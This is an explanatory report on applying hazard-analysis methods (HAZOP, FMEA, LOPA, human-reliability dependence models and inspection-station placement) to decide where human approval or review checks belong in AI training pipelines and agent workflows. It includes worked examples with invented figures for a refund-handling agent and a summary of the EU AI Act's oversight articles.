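# Using Hazard Analysis to Decide Where Human Oversight Belongs in AI Pipelines

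## HAZOP, FMEA and the question of where to put a human check

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) and a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) are structured methods for identifying in advance how a process can fail. In a HAZOP, a team goes through a process part by part and uses short prompts to imagine how each part could depart from its design. In an FMEA, analysts list the ways each part or step can fail and score the effects. Engineers have used both methods for decades, and researchers have begun to apply them to the building of AI models and to AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks by calling software tools.

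Hazard analysis is attractive for AI because the people who check AI systems' work have far more to check than they have time to read. Suppose a company runs an agent on 500 tasks a day and each task takes 40 tool calls, for a total of 20,000 calls. A reviewer who spends thirty seconds on each call gets through 960 in an eight-hour day, less than 5 percent. Someone has to decide which calls, or which other points in the process, a person should check, and the rules that require human oversight seldom specify which. Gaube, Langer and colleagues observe in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) that people often propose oversight as a safeguard without specifying what it should entail.

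A hazard analysis might fill that gap, since it lists the places where things can go wrong. For that to work, the analysis has to find the failure, and a person at that point has to catch it. These two requirements are easy to confuse. A team could analyze the hazards flawlessly and still put a reviewer where the error is invisible, or it could put a sharp-eyed reviewer at a step where almost nothing goes wrong.

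This section considers two pipelines, model development and an agent's task. In model development, developers collect data, and people or other models label each item with the answer the model should learn. The developers then train the model on the labelled data, evaluate it on data it has not seen, release it, and monitor it in use. An agent's task is shorter. A user gives an instruction, and the agent makes a plan, carries out a series of tool calls (a search, a change to a file, a payment) and returns a result. A faulty batch of labels can spoil many of the finished model's answers, but developers may have weeks to find it. A faulty tool call usually spoils only one task, but it can do so in under a second.

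### How a HAZOP works

The British chemical company ICI developed HAZOP in the 1960s. Crawley (2018), in *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*, traces it to 1964, when one of ICI's divisions examined the design of a new phenol plant by "method study", a technique for questioning each step of a job. ICI was scaling up its plants quickly, and some went badly. One took about three years to reach full capacity, and the company abandoned another within six months of startup. A team tried the full method on a boiler plant in 1968, and the Chemical Industries Association published the first guide in 1977. According to ASEMS Online's *HAZOP*, a guide from the UK Ministry of Defence, ICI also complained that the quality of its existing reviews depended too heavily on who sat on the team. Chemical companies took up HAZOP widely after the disaster at Flixborough in England, which killed 28 people in 1974.

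The New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) set out the procedure for a chemical plant. The team has about five to eight members, including the engineers who designed the plant and the manager who will run it. An independent person experienced in the method chairs the team, and at least one member needs the authority to approve costly changes. The team works from a full diagram of the plant and examines one node at a time. A node is a single part or step, such as a stretch of pipe.

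At each node the designer explains the design intent, meaning what the part is for and how it should behave. The chair then goes through a list of guide words, such as NO, MORE, LESS, AS WELL AS and OTHER THAN. A guide word joined to a quantity gives a deviation, so NO and "flow" make NO FLOW. The team asks what could cause the deviation, what would result, and which safeguards already prevent it, detect it or limit the harm. If the safeguards look too weak, the team records an action and names the person responsible for it. The meeting is for finding problems, and the guidelines advise against trying to solve the hard ones on the spot. The team also considers whether the operator will know that the deviation is happening, a question in the guidelines' flow chart that bears directly on human checks. If the operator won't know, the team has to specify a way to detect it.

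The table shows two illustrative worksheet rows, one for a cooling line in a chemical plant and one for labelling posts for a model that sorts them into harmless, spam and threats.

| Node and design intent | Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguard | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling-water line: carry heat away from a reactor | NO flow of coolant | The pump stops, or a fitter leaves a valve closed after maintenance | The reactor overheats and may burst | High-temperature alarm; relief valve | Instrument engineer to fit a low-flow alarm that also shuts off the feed |
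| Labelling: give the model enough correct examples of all three classes | LESS data of one class (threats) | The instructions contain no examples of veiled threats, so labellers mark them as harmless | The trained model misses threats | A count of labels per class | Data lead to have a specialist reread a sample of "harmless" posts before training |

The second row also shows why a check at a later step might not be enough. If one post in 200 is a threat, a model that misses every threat can still be right 99.5 percent of the time, so an evaluator who looks only at overall accuracy will not notice the problem. If the evaluation data has the same wrong labels, even a separate score for threats will be misleading.

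A single deviation can call for different remedies depending on its cause. ASEMS Online works through the transfer of fuel from a tanker to a ship, where NO FLOW could come from a closed valve on either side of the pump. The worksheet recommends an automatic cut-out for a closed valve on the inlet side, which starves the pump and may damage it. For a closed valve on the outlet side, it recommends a checklist on which the operator confirms the valve positions at every stage. A team that identified only the deviation would not have known whether to choose a device or a human check.

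An AI pipeline is more like what chemical engineers call a batch process, a sequence of distinct operations, than a continuous one. This affects how to apply HAZOP, whose inventors had large continuous plants in mind. Crawley reports that many teams in the 1980s overlooked possible outcomes because they studied batch processes as if they were continuous, when each step needed its own analysis and guide words. ASEMS Online adds that a team studying a batch process needs to know the condition for moving from each step to the next. In model development, that condition might be a minimum score before release. An agent might have no such condition and simply make one tool call after another.

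The New South Wales guidelines claim that guide words lead a team through every conceivable departure from the design, but concede that the choice of words strongly influences what the team finds, and that the result also depends on the accuracy of the drawings and the skill of the team. Crawley, who has long experience of the method, warns that mental fatigue can overtake a team within five minutes and that the leader should then stop, even halfway through a node.

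One of Crawley's examples shows what a good study can achieve. In 1984 a HAZOP for the Clyde oil platform found that a surge of gas could blow out the liquid seal in a vessel that separates gas from drilling mud, and the design was changed to make the seal deeper. On Deepwater Horizon, the rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, the corresponding vessel was a standard item, and its seal blew out, releasing gas into the drilling area. The case is striking, but an advocate of the method chose it with hindsight, and it cannot show how often such studies miss hazards.

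### FMEA and its scores

FMEA is the older method. The United States military issued a procedure for it in 1949, NASA used it in the Apollo programme, and car makers adopted it in the 1970s. Analysts list the parts or steps of a system, the ways each one can fail (the failure modes), and the effect of each failure. In the common scored version, they also score each failure on three scales, usually from 1 to 10. Severity measures how bad the effect is, and occurrence measures how often the failure happens. Confusingly for newcomers, a high detectability score means that the failure is hard to notice, so 10 marks a failure that the existing controls will almost certainly miss. Analysts multiply the three scores to get the risk priority number (RPN), which can range from 1 to 1,000, and usually deal with the highest numbers first.

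Take an agent that pays suppliers' invoices. The scores here are illustrative.

| Step | Failure mode | Effect | Cause | Current control | Severity | Occurrence | Detectability | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call that sends a payment | The agent enters an out-of-date account number | The money goes to a stranger and is hard to recover | An old record in the supplier database | Monthly reconciliation of accounts | 8 | 3 | 7 | 168 |

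Now suppose an accountant compares the account number with the supplier's own paperwork before each payment leaves. The analysts might lower the detectability score from 7 to 2, and the RPN falls to 8 × 3 × 2 = 48. On paper the check has removed more than two thirds of the risk. But the 2 is the analysts' guess about the accountant, and nothing in the arithmetic tests whether somebody on the ninetieth invoice of the day will spot two transposed digits. (The RPN has defects of its own as a way of ranking risks, since it multiplies ranks as though they were measured quantities.)

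HAZOP analysts start from a deviation in the process and look for its causes and consequences, while FMEA analysts start from the failure of a particular part or step and trace its effects. According to the New South Wales guidelines, analysts using basic FMEA assume the failure can happen and do not look specifically for its cause, although scored versions usually list one because it is hard to estimate a frequency without it.

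The choice between HAZOP and FMEA matters for an AI pipeline because sometimes every part works as designed and the result is still wrong. In the labelling example, the labellers follow their instructions and the software stores every label correctly, yet the threat class ends up with too few examples. A HAZOP team finds this with the guide word LESS, whereas an FMEA team finds it only if somebody thinks to count incomplete instructions as a failure mode. FMEA is well suited to a discrete action such as a payment, where it is fairly easy to name what can fail and useful to rank the failures.

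The guidelines call FMEA ineffective at identifying combinations of equipment failures that lead to accidents, and ASEMS Online lists a focus on single failures among HAZOP's disadvantages. The guidelines also note that an FMEA does not usually consider human operators specifically, which limits its use for deciding where to put a human check. A newer method, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), starts from the commands and feedback that pass between controllers, whether human or machine.

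### Approval, monitoring and review

A human check is a point where a person inspects something and can stop or correct it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call the terms "human-in-the-loop", "human-on-the-loop" and "human oversight" "vexingly ambiguous". Asking when the person acts is clearer than relying on these terms.

With approval, a person must consent before an action is taken, so an agent might draft a payment and wait. This can prevent harm altogether, but the work stops at every request. With monitoring, a person watches the process as it runs and can interrupt it, as when an engineer follows a training run or a user follows an agent's steps on a screen. This helps only if the person can react before the damage occurs. With review, a person examines what has already happened, for example by reading an agent's logs the next morning. Review cannot reverse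 a payment, but it can reveal a fault that would otherwise affect the next hundred payments.

Whether a check counts as review or approval depends on the step one has in mind. When a specialist rereads a sample of labels, that is a review of labelling, but it is also an approval for training if training cannot start without it. A rule that requires "review" without naming a step therefore leaves open what kind of check is needed, as well as how much checking. The legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg points out that people may monitor every output or only selected samples, and may do so always or only when an affected person asks. Her talk is printed in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues' report on a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany.

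The seminar defines human oversight broadly, as "a human activity to monitor and intervene in AI-supported tasks ...", with the aim of reducing risks sufficiently. Langer and colleagues say its effectiveness depends on four properties of the overseer: epistemic access (the person can find out what is going on), causal power (the person can change the outcome), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The first two bear directly on where to place a check. An executive who signs off a release can block it but may never see a label, while a contractor who labels posts sees the problem every day but has no power over the release. A good place for a check is one where the overseer has both access and power, and in many pipelines someone has to create such a place deliberately.

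In a later paper from the same seminar, Gaube and colleagues shift the emphasis from activity to results, assessing oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They warn that a poor design can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. They also extend oversight beyond single outputs to include developers who monitor a system's performance over weeks and retrain it. Both definitions still centre on systems in use. A check on training data before any system exists is a borderline case under them, although a hazard analysis may well identify that as the place where a check is needed.

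### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers risk analysis and human oversight in separate articles. Both articles apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used for hiring or border control and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products.

*Article 9*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires a risk management system throughout the AI system's life. The provider, meaning the developer, must identify and evaluate the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, take account of data from the system's actual use, and adopt measures against the risks. The provider should first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then use control measures for those that design cannot eliminate, and finally inform and, where appropriate, train the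 organisations that use the system. The remaining risk must be acceptable. The provider could use a HAZOP or an FMEA for much of the risk identification, but the article does not specify a method.

*Article 14*, from the same European Commission edition, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. This is the closest the article comes to linking the placement of a human check to hazard analysis, and it leaves that placement to the provider.

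Article 14 fixes a human check at a definite step only once. When a remote biometric identification system matches a person, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this double check in policing, migration, border control and asylum if it considers the check disproportionate.

Neither article applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in effect since July 2026, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. The rules will cover systems already on the market by then only if their design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers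 of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The start was delayed partly because the technical standards meant to put the articles into practice were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, with the rest still in development.

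## From a hazard worksheet to a place for a human check

The AI Act leaves providers to decide where to place most checks. A finished HAZOP or FMEA worksheet lists failures but doesn't determine where people should check for them. People can often catch one failure at several steps, and a check at one step may cover several failures, some much better than others. For example, if an agent is about to send money to the wrong account, somebody could catch the error while reading the agent's plan, while approving the payment, or the next morning if the bank can still recall the money.

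Guidance for process engineers has the same gap. In *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs*, safety consultants Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) discuss when a plant may rely on an operator as an "independent protection layer", or IPL. They observe that the industry's two standard books on the subject set criteria for such a layer but don't explain how to decide when to use a person. Both books leave that decision to the HAZOP team or to the analyst who works on the scenario afterwards.

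### What a check is worth

The missing step is a short calculation. For each failure on the worksheet, the analyst estimates how often it happens, how much it costs each time, and the chance that a person at the proposed place catches it. The analyst multiplies the three and adds up the products:

value of a check = sum over all failures of (frequency × loss × detection rate)

"Catches" has to mean that the person notices the failure and can still prevent the loss. If a reviewer spots every wrong payment the next morning but recovers the money only a third of the time, their detection rate for this purpose is one third. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research on agents, similarly calls it an error to treat an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

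Suppose a company uses an agent to handle refund requests. The agent reads the request, makes a plan, writes the refund to the company's database, and writes a summary for the customer service staff. The payment system pays out the refunds recorded in the database. Over 10,000 tasks, the three failures in the worksheet cost the company $62,500. All figures in this example are invented.

| Failure | Cases | Loss per case | Total loss |
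|---|---|---|---|
| Refund goes to the wrong account | 20 | $500 | $10,000 |
| Wrong database write (the agent overwrites other customers' records) | 5 | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| Misleading summary | 50 | $50 | $2,500 |

The company can have an employee approve the agent's plan, approve the database write just before the agent makes it, or review the finished task.

| Place of the check | Detection rate: wrong account | Detection rate: wrong write | Detection rate: misleading summary | Failures caught | Loss averted |
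|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan approval | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 12 | $6,000 |
| Approval before the write | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 10.5 | $29,000 |
| Review afterwards | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 31.5 | $9,250 |

The zeros come from the order of the steps. The plan does not contain the exact database command, so nobody can spot a bad one there, and the summary does not exist until the agent has finished. The later review has a rate of only 0.1 for wrong writes because most of the damage is done before anyone looks.

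Review after the write catches three times as many failures as approval before it, but averts less than a third as much loss. Of the 31.5 failures caught by the later review, 25 are misleading summaries, worth $1,250 in total. A company should therefore choose the later review if it wants to catch the most failures, and approval before the write if it wants to avert the most harm. Companies that want to avert harm can easily choose the later review by mistake, because managers can count corrections much more easily than losses that never happened.

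The ranking also depends heavily on the detection rates. If tired approvers notice only a quarter as much before the write, their rates fall to 0.1 and 0.125, and the check averts $7,250. The later review averts $9,250, so it becomes the better place, assuming its reviewers are not just as tired. The two checks avert the same amount when the approvers keep about 32 percent of their original detection rates. An analyst can calculate this break-even point without knowing the true rates, and it at least shows how wrong the guesses must be before the decision changes.

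The company also can't just add up the values of two checks. When approval before the write works at full strength, only 12 wrong accounts and 2.5 wrong writes reach the later reviewer. That reviewer then averts $1,800 on the accounts, $2,500 on the writes and $1,250 on the summaries, for a total of $5,550 instead of $9,250. So the analyst should recalculate after placing each check.

If an employee paid $40 an hour spends thirty seconds on each of the 10,000 tasks, a check costs about $3,333, plus whatever the company loses when the employee wrongly blocks a good refund. Approval before the write saves far more than it costs, but adding the later review brings a net gain of only about $2,200. Having software pick out the riskiest tenth of the tasks for review might be cheaper. If that tenth contained four of the five bad writes, an approver who read only that tenth would still prevent $20,000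 in losses from bad writes, for about $333 of reading time.

The arithmetic is simple, but its inputs are hard to get. Frequencies can come from an agent's logs once it has run for a while, but before release they are usually a team's opinion. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, compared two hospital teams' FMEA scores for the use of two antibiotics with three years of incident reports. They found little relationship between how often the teams thought a failure occurred and how often staff reported it. Staff who reported the one failure that a team expected every three or four days had rated it "rare". Incident reports are a poor standard because staff leave many incidents unreported, but with frequencies this uncertain, it makes sense to try a few other values before placing a check. The best source for detection rates is a test with planted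 errors, which researchers have run in radiotherapy.

### Why the risk priority number can pick the wrong place

An FMEA team might object that it already has a number for ranking failures. The table shows one reasonable way to score the refund agent's failures.

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detectability | RPN | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading summary | 2 | 8 | 10 | 160 | $2,500 |
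| Wrong account | 5 | 6 | 5 | 150 | $10,000 |
| Wrong database write | 9 | 4 | 4 | 144 | $50,000 |

Ranking the failures by RPN puts them in the reverse order of their losses. A team that dealt with the highest RPN first would start with the summaries, where even a perfect reviewer could save only $2,500.

The scores are ranks on what statisticians call an ordinal scale, so multiplying them has no definite meaning. A severity of 9 is worse than a severity of 5, but the scale doesn't define how much worse. In the hospital FMEAs that Shebl and colleagues examined, an occurrence score of 5 meant once every six months, 8 meant about once a month, and 9 meant once every three or four days. The three steps from 5 to 8 multiplied the frequency by about six, while the single step from 8 to 9 multiplied it by eight or nine.

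The refund agent shows why this matters. Suppose a second team agrees with the first about which failure is mildest and which is worst, but writes the severities as 1, 5 and 10 where the first team wrote 2, 5 and 9. The summaries now score 1 × 8 × 10 = 80, the wrong accounts still score 150, and the wrong writes score 10 × 4 × 4 = 160. The ranking has turned upside down although both teams put the severities in the same order. (It now happens to match the losses, but that is luck.)

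The reliability engineer John Bowles made the standard case against the RPN in *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization in a Failure Modes Effects and Criticality Analysis* (2005), calling the method "seriously flawed from a technical perspective". Besides the misuse of ranks, he raised several other objections, which Shebl and colleagues explain with examples.

The 1,000 possible combinations of three scores from 1 to 10 produce only 120 different RPNs, so 88 percent of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 can never occur, including every multiple of 11. The three highest possible values are 1,000, 900 and 810, and it is unclear whether the gap between 1,000 and 900 means more than the gap between 900 and 810.

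Very different failures can also have the same RPN. For example, 24 combinations of scores give an RPN of 60. One describes a catastrophe that happens fairly often and that the existing controls will almost certainly catch (10 × 6 × 1), and another describes a trivial failure that happens just as often and that the controls will almost certainly miss (1 × 6 × 10).

A one-point change in a rating also has uneven effects on the RPN. With severity listed first, 3 × 8 × 8 and 8 × 3 × 8 both give 192, but raising severity by one point brings the first to 256 and the second only to 216. Bowles's last objection was that nobody can generally compare two RPNs without some measure of cost that shows how much a point of severity is worth in points of occurrence or detectability. The value of a check includes such a measure because it uses losses in dollars and frequencies in cases. These are harder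 to estimate than ratings, but a company can later correct the estimates by counting the cases.

Detectability scores pose a further difficulty when deciding where to place a human check. A failure that the existing controls miss gets a higher RPN, which is sensible if the aim is to find gaps in those controls. But some failures get past them because they are hard for anyone to see, and a reviewer may miss them too. The detectability score describes the existing controls, so it doesn't measure how well a new reviewer would do at a particular step, which is what the placement of a check depends on.

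### When engineers let a human response count

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) is the process industry's method for deciding how far to rely on each safeguard. The analyst takes one accident scenario, often from a HAZOP, estimates how often its starting event occurs, and multiplies that frequency by the chance that each safeguard fails. If a cooling pump stops once in ten years, and an automatic shutdown and an operator's response to an alarm each fail one time in ten, the reactor should overheat once in 1,000 years. This multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. For this reason, analysts may count a person as a layer of protection only if the person's response meets several conditions.

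Bridges and colleagues require layers to be independent, so that no single failure can disable two of them. If an operator's mistake starts the scenario, the analyst must not count on the same operator to correct it, because whatever caused the mistake, such as tiredness or a faulty instruction, is probably still there. One of their HAZOP worksheets, for a group of storage tanks, applies this rule to an operator who doesn't switch away from an emptying tank in time. The worksheet lists the ordinary level display and its alarm as a safeguard but doesn't count them, because a misreading of that display is part of the cause. It counts a separate alarm with its own sensors, provided that every operator practises the response once a year. This alarm leaves the operator more than an hour to switch tanks.

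In a talk, Britain's safety regulator (HSE, 2016) gave three more cases in which an operator is not an independent layer. The operator may have to use a valve that belongs to another layer, may depend on the control system's own sensor and alarm, or may have other demands on their time. Similar problems arise when people oversee an AI agent. A user who writes an ambiguous instruction and then approves the agent's plan is checking for their own mistake. A reviewer who sees only the agent's account of what it did is like the operator who depends on the control system's sensor, because the account may be wrong.

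The operator must also have enough time to respond. Bridges and colleagues add up the time the operator needs to detect the problem, decide what to do and do it, and the total must fit within a maximum allowable response time. They usually want that maximum to be no more than half the time between the deviation and the accident. The maximum should also exceed five minutes if the operator works from the control room and ten if the operator has to go into the plant. If operators find a problem only on rounds made every four hours, the detection time is at least four hours. Analysts may give no credit for a response that requires the operator to diagnose a novel fault.

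In practice, LOPA's time condition rules out monitoring for fast, irreversible actions, because a person who only watches an agent's tool calls would usually react too late. That leaves approval, which meets the condition because the agent waits. Review afterwards could qualify only where the harm builds up slowly, as it can with faulty training labels.

In addition to providing a procedure and a training course, the plant must test the response and keep the results. Somebody must also audit the testing, typically after one year and then every five years. Bridges and colleagues report drills at three companies in which supervisors handed randomly chosen operators a card describing an alarm and timed their responses. In 98 tests covering twelve alarm responses, every operator took the right action in time. Average response times ranged from two to seven minutes, and the time limits ranged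 from ten to thirty minutes.

These results are encouraging but limited. Some alarms had only five tests, and five successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 45 percent (at the usual 95 percent confidence level). Pooling all 98 tests lowers that upper bound to about 3 percent, if one accepts the companies' view that similar operators perform alike on similar tasks. A more important limitation for AI is that operators learned of the alarm from a card, so the drills measured whether people act correctly once they know something is wrong. Someone reading an agent's proposed database write has to notice the problem first, and that is most of the task.

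If a response meets every condition, the analyst may give it a failure probability of 0.1, which assumes that it works nine times in ten. Bridges and colleagues allow no more credit than that, and none if the estimated failure probability is above 0.1. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) found that some companies gave an operator's response to an alarm no credit, while others credited it with reducing risk a hundredfold. In France, *Approach for evaluating human safety barriers* (2009), by the state institute for industrial risk, INERIS, cites a ministry guide that normally limits an operator to confidence level 1, roughly a tenfold reduction, but allows level 2 for a redundant check by someone who does not run the process. INERIS would sometimes grant level 2 without that third party.

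Analysts do not always follow strict rules. After a fuel depot exploded at Buncefield in England in 2005, Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009), in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, examined studies that operators of similar sites had sent to the regulator. They looked at seven in detail. Some were inconsistent in how they treated dependence between the starting event and the safeguards, and in all seven, human error dominated a number of the estimates. Only one included a sensitivity analysis, which varied a single quantity. Sensitivity analysis is the kind of calculation that showed how tired reviewers could reverse the ranking for the refund agent.

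The best check on the refund agent would receive no credit under LOPA. The approver misses half of the wrong database writes, five times the permitted failure rate, but still averts $25,000 of losses on writes alone. Analysts use LOPA to decide whether a plant can rely on a person enough to do without another safeguard, whereas the value of a check is for comparing places to put it. The company would be right to put its approver before the write, but that doesn't make the write safe. If a single bad write could ruin the company, it also needs another safeguard, such as a hard limit on how many records the agent can change.

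### Two checkers who miss the same errors

Adding a second checker can reduce the number of missed errors. If each checker independently misses 30 percent of errors, 9 percent (0.3 × 0.3) get past both. But in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, Swain and Guttmann (1980) call such independence between a worker and the person who checks the work "most unusual". Their handbook, which the United States nuclear regulator published as NUREG/CR-1278, defines five levels of dependence. Each level has a formula for the chance that the second person fails given that the first has failed, based on the second person's chance of failing when working alone.

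| Level of dependence | Chance that the second checker misses, given that the first missed | With k = 0.3 | Share of errors both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.30 | 9% |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 0.335 | about 10% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 0.40 | 12% |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 0.65 | 19.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 | 30% |

With high dependence, a second checker reduces misses from 30 percent to 19.5 percent, while an independent one would reduce them to 9 percent. Dependence raises the miss rate by a larger factor when the checkers are good. If two people each miss one error in 100, they would both miss one in 10,000 if independent, but about one in 200 at high dependence, which is fifty times as many.

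To choose a level, the analyst considers how close together the two tasks are in time and space, to what extent they serve the same function, and how alike the two people are in training, status and responsibility. If two levels seem equally suitable, Swain and Guttmann recommend the higher one. They illustrate the levels with a tax return. A firm that fills in the return from a customer's own figures depends completely on them, and will repeat any believable mistake. People who check their own addition by adding the column in the same direction are highly dependent on their first attempt. Adding in the opposite direction makes the dependence low, and after a day's wait the second addition is practically independent. But waiting does not help much with an ambiguous instruction, which the same person will probably misread in the same way the next day.

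The tax firm is like a reviewer who approves a database write after reading only the agent's description of it. Zhu and Cai therefore want verification to compare the system's actual state with what the user asked for, rather than rely on the model's report of success.

Dependence can also come from shared equipment. Swain and Guttmann consider a technician who calibrates three instruments with the same test device. If the technician got each one wrong independently one time in a hundred, all three would be wrong once in a million jobs. But if the technician sets up the test device wrongly one time in a hundred, all three instruments will seem to need adjusting whenever that happens. Swain and Guttmann guess that nine technicians in ten will become suspicious at the second instrument, while the tenth will adjust all three. All three would then be wrong once in 1,000 jobs, a thousand times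 the first estimate. Evaluators who share a mislabelled evaluation set have the same problem.

The formulas look more exact than they are. Swain and Guttmann chose the three middle levels to lie about 5, 15 and 50 percent of the way from independence to certain failure, and did so because the results seemed believable. They had tried 25, 50 and 75 percent and dropped them because the jump from zero to low dependence was much too large. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that analysts have used the values unchanged for more than forty years, although the handbook itself recommended revising them as data came in. (THERP is the name of the handbook's method.)

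Yang and Park estimated dependence from the errors of student operators who started up a simulated reactor. Across eight pairs of actions, the estimates ranged from about 20 percent to 100 percent, too widely to fit any one of the handbook's levels. However, each estimate rests on only one or two trials in which both actions failed, and a single student performed both actions in each pair, so the study is weak evidence about two people checking an agent. The formulas are best used to test a plan, since a second check that is worthwhile only at zero dependence probably isn't worth adding.

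The later review of the refund agent is close to that position. The figure of $5,550 assumed that the reviewer was independent of the approver. At high dependence, the reviewer catches 15% rather than 30% of the wrong accounts that the approver missed, and 5% rather than 10% of the wrong writes. The detection rate for summaries doesn't change, since the approver never saw them. The review then adds $3,400, barely more than its cost of $3,333. The company could get more from the same employee by having them check something the approver did not see, such as the bank's record of where the money went.

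### Inspection stations on a production line

Operations researchers have studied where factories should inspect along a production line since the 1960s. Inspecting early avoids further work on a spoiled item, while inspecting late catches faults from every earlier step, though repairs may by then be expensive. In *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort* (1964), Lindsay and Bishop looked for the places and amounts of inspection that minimize the total cost of inspection and scrap. They showed that the cheapest plan is among a limited set of extreme plans, which in models of this kind usually means inspecting either every item or none at a given point.

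An invented production line with two steps shows how the best place to inspect depends on costs. Each step spoils one sound item in ten. An inspection costs $2 and catches 80 percent of spoiled items. Repair after the first step costs $5, and a spoiled item that reaches the customer costs $50. The table gives the expected cost per item for two prices of repair at the end of the line.

| Plan | Late repair costs $15 | Late repair costs $40 |
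|---|---|---|
| No inspection | $9.50 | $9.50 |
| Inspect after the first step only | $8.30 | $8.30 |
| Inspect after the second step only | $6.18 | $9.98 |
| Inspect after both | $7.00 | $9.36 |

The factory should inspect once at the end if late repair is cheap, but once after the first step if it is expensive. In the expensive case, a single inspection at the end is worse than none. The fault rates and the inspector's skill are the same in both columns. Model development often resembles the expensive case, because correcting labels before training takes some of the labellers' time, while correcting them afterwards means paying for the training again.

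With two possible places for a check there are four plans to compare, but with twenty there are more than a million. The usual solution is dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end. The analyst first finds the cheapest action at the last step for each probability that the arriving item is spoiled. In the example with $15 repairs, it pays to inspect there if that probability is above about 7 percent, and with $40 repairs only if it is above 25 percent. The analyst then moves back one step, chooses the cheapest action there given the best later responses, and repeats this until reaching the start of the line. This method accounts for how an early check reduces the value of a later one, which the refund company had to work out by hand.

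*Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process* (Eppen and Hurst, 1974) extended the method to inspectors who make mistakes. Eppen and Hurst found that the best policy at a step is usually to inspect in one range of conditions and not in another, as with the thresholds of 7 and 25 percent. They also found exceptions, so a rule such as "approve whenever the risk is above 10 percent" can be wrong even if it is based on accurate numbers.

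The method needs extensive data on how often each step introduces a fault, how often inspectors miss faults or reject sound items, and what inspection, repair and escaped faults cost. *Location and sequencing of imperfect inspection operations in serial multi-stage production systems* also includes mistakes in repairs, which matter for AI because retraining a model to remove one fault can introduce another. A factory that makes the same part thousands of times a day can measure all this, but a developer who trains a large model twice a year cannot learn the fault rate of each step from experience. A company whose agent does 500 tasks a day might come close to learning it. The method also assumes a fixed sequence of steps, whereas agents choose their next step as they go and may take a different route each time.

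*The Critical Horizon* (2026) applies the inspection problem to long chains of AI reasoning and needs less data. It addresses how hard it is to tell from the final result alone which step was responsible when every later step blurs the evidence. With checkpoints, the evidence has to survive only until the next check. If every step blurs the evidence equally, the worst case depends on the longest stretch between a step and the next check, so even spacing is best. For a task of forty tool calls with three checks, that means a check after every ten calls. If some steps blur the evidence more than others, the checks should be closer together around those steps. This could help a developer who wants to learn where an agent goes wrong but has no failure rates yet. It is less suited to preventing harm because the spacing does not account for losses. For example, the agent might overwrite the database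 just before an evenly spaced check that reviews only a harmless search.

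## What accident records say about hazard analysis in chemical plants

The value of a check, as calculated for the refund agent, includes only the failures that the analysts thought of. If they overlook a failure, its losses don't count towards the value of any check in the pipeline, and a check that catches it does so by luck. Chemical plants have decades of accident reports, so researchers can compare what went wrong with what an analysis identified beforehand, or could have identified.

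### How many causes the methods would find

Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected descriptions of 51 accidents and disturbances at seven Finnish process plants and added 18 from a data bank. They used each description as evidence of what had contributed to the event. Assessors then judged which of these contributors each of four methods would have identified if applied to the whole plant. The methods were HAZOP, FMEA, action error analysis (which looks for mistakes in operators' actions) and the management oversight and risk tree (a branching checklist of technical and organisational failings).

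Overall, the assessors judged that the methods would have found 55 percent of the contributors. The share was 66 percent for physical equipment, 49 percent for human actions, and 33 percent for management and information. The hardest contributors to identify were maintenance errors, design errors and misdiagnosis of the state of the process, such as operators believing that a filling tank is empty. The assessors expected an analysis to cover management failings mostly in general terms. A general worksheet entry, such as a note that instructions could be unclear, does little to help someone decide where to put a check because it doesn't identify the instruction that caused the accident.

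Nobody carried out these analyses before the accidents. The assessors already knew what had happened, and hindsight makes a cause look easier to find than it would be for a tired team working from an out-of-date drawing. The 55 percent figure is therefore probably too high.

A different bias could make the estimate too low. Suppose a plant has 100 potential contributors to accidents, a team finds 80 of them, and the company removes 60 of those. Of the 40 that remain, the team found 20. A researcher who looked only at later accidents would conclude that the analysis finds half of all contributors, when it found 80 percent. How much this affects the Finnish figures depends on how much analysis the plants had already done. The order of the three categories is probably more reliable than the percentages, since the biases would have to differ greatly between equipment and management to reverse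 it.

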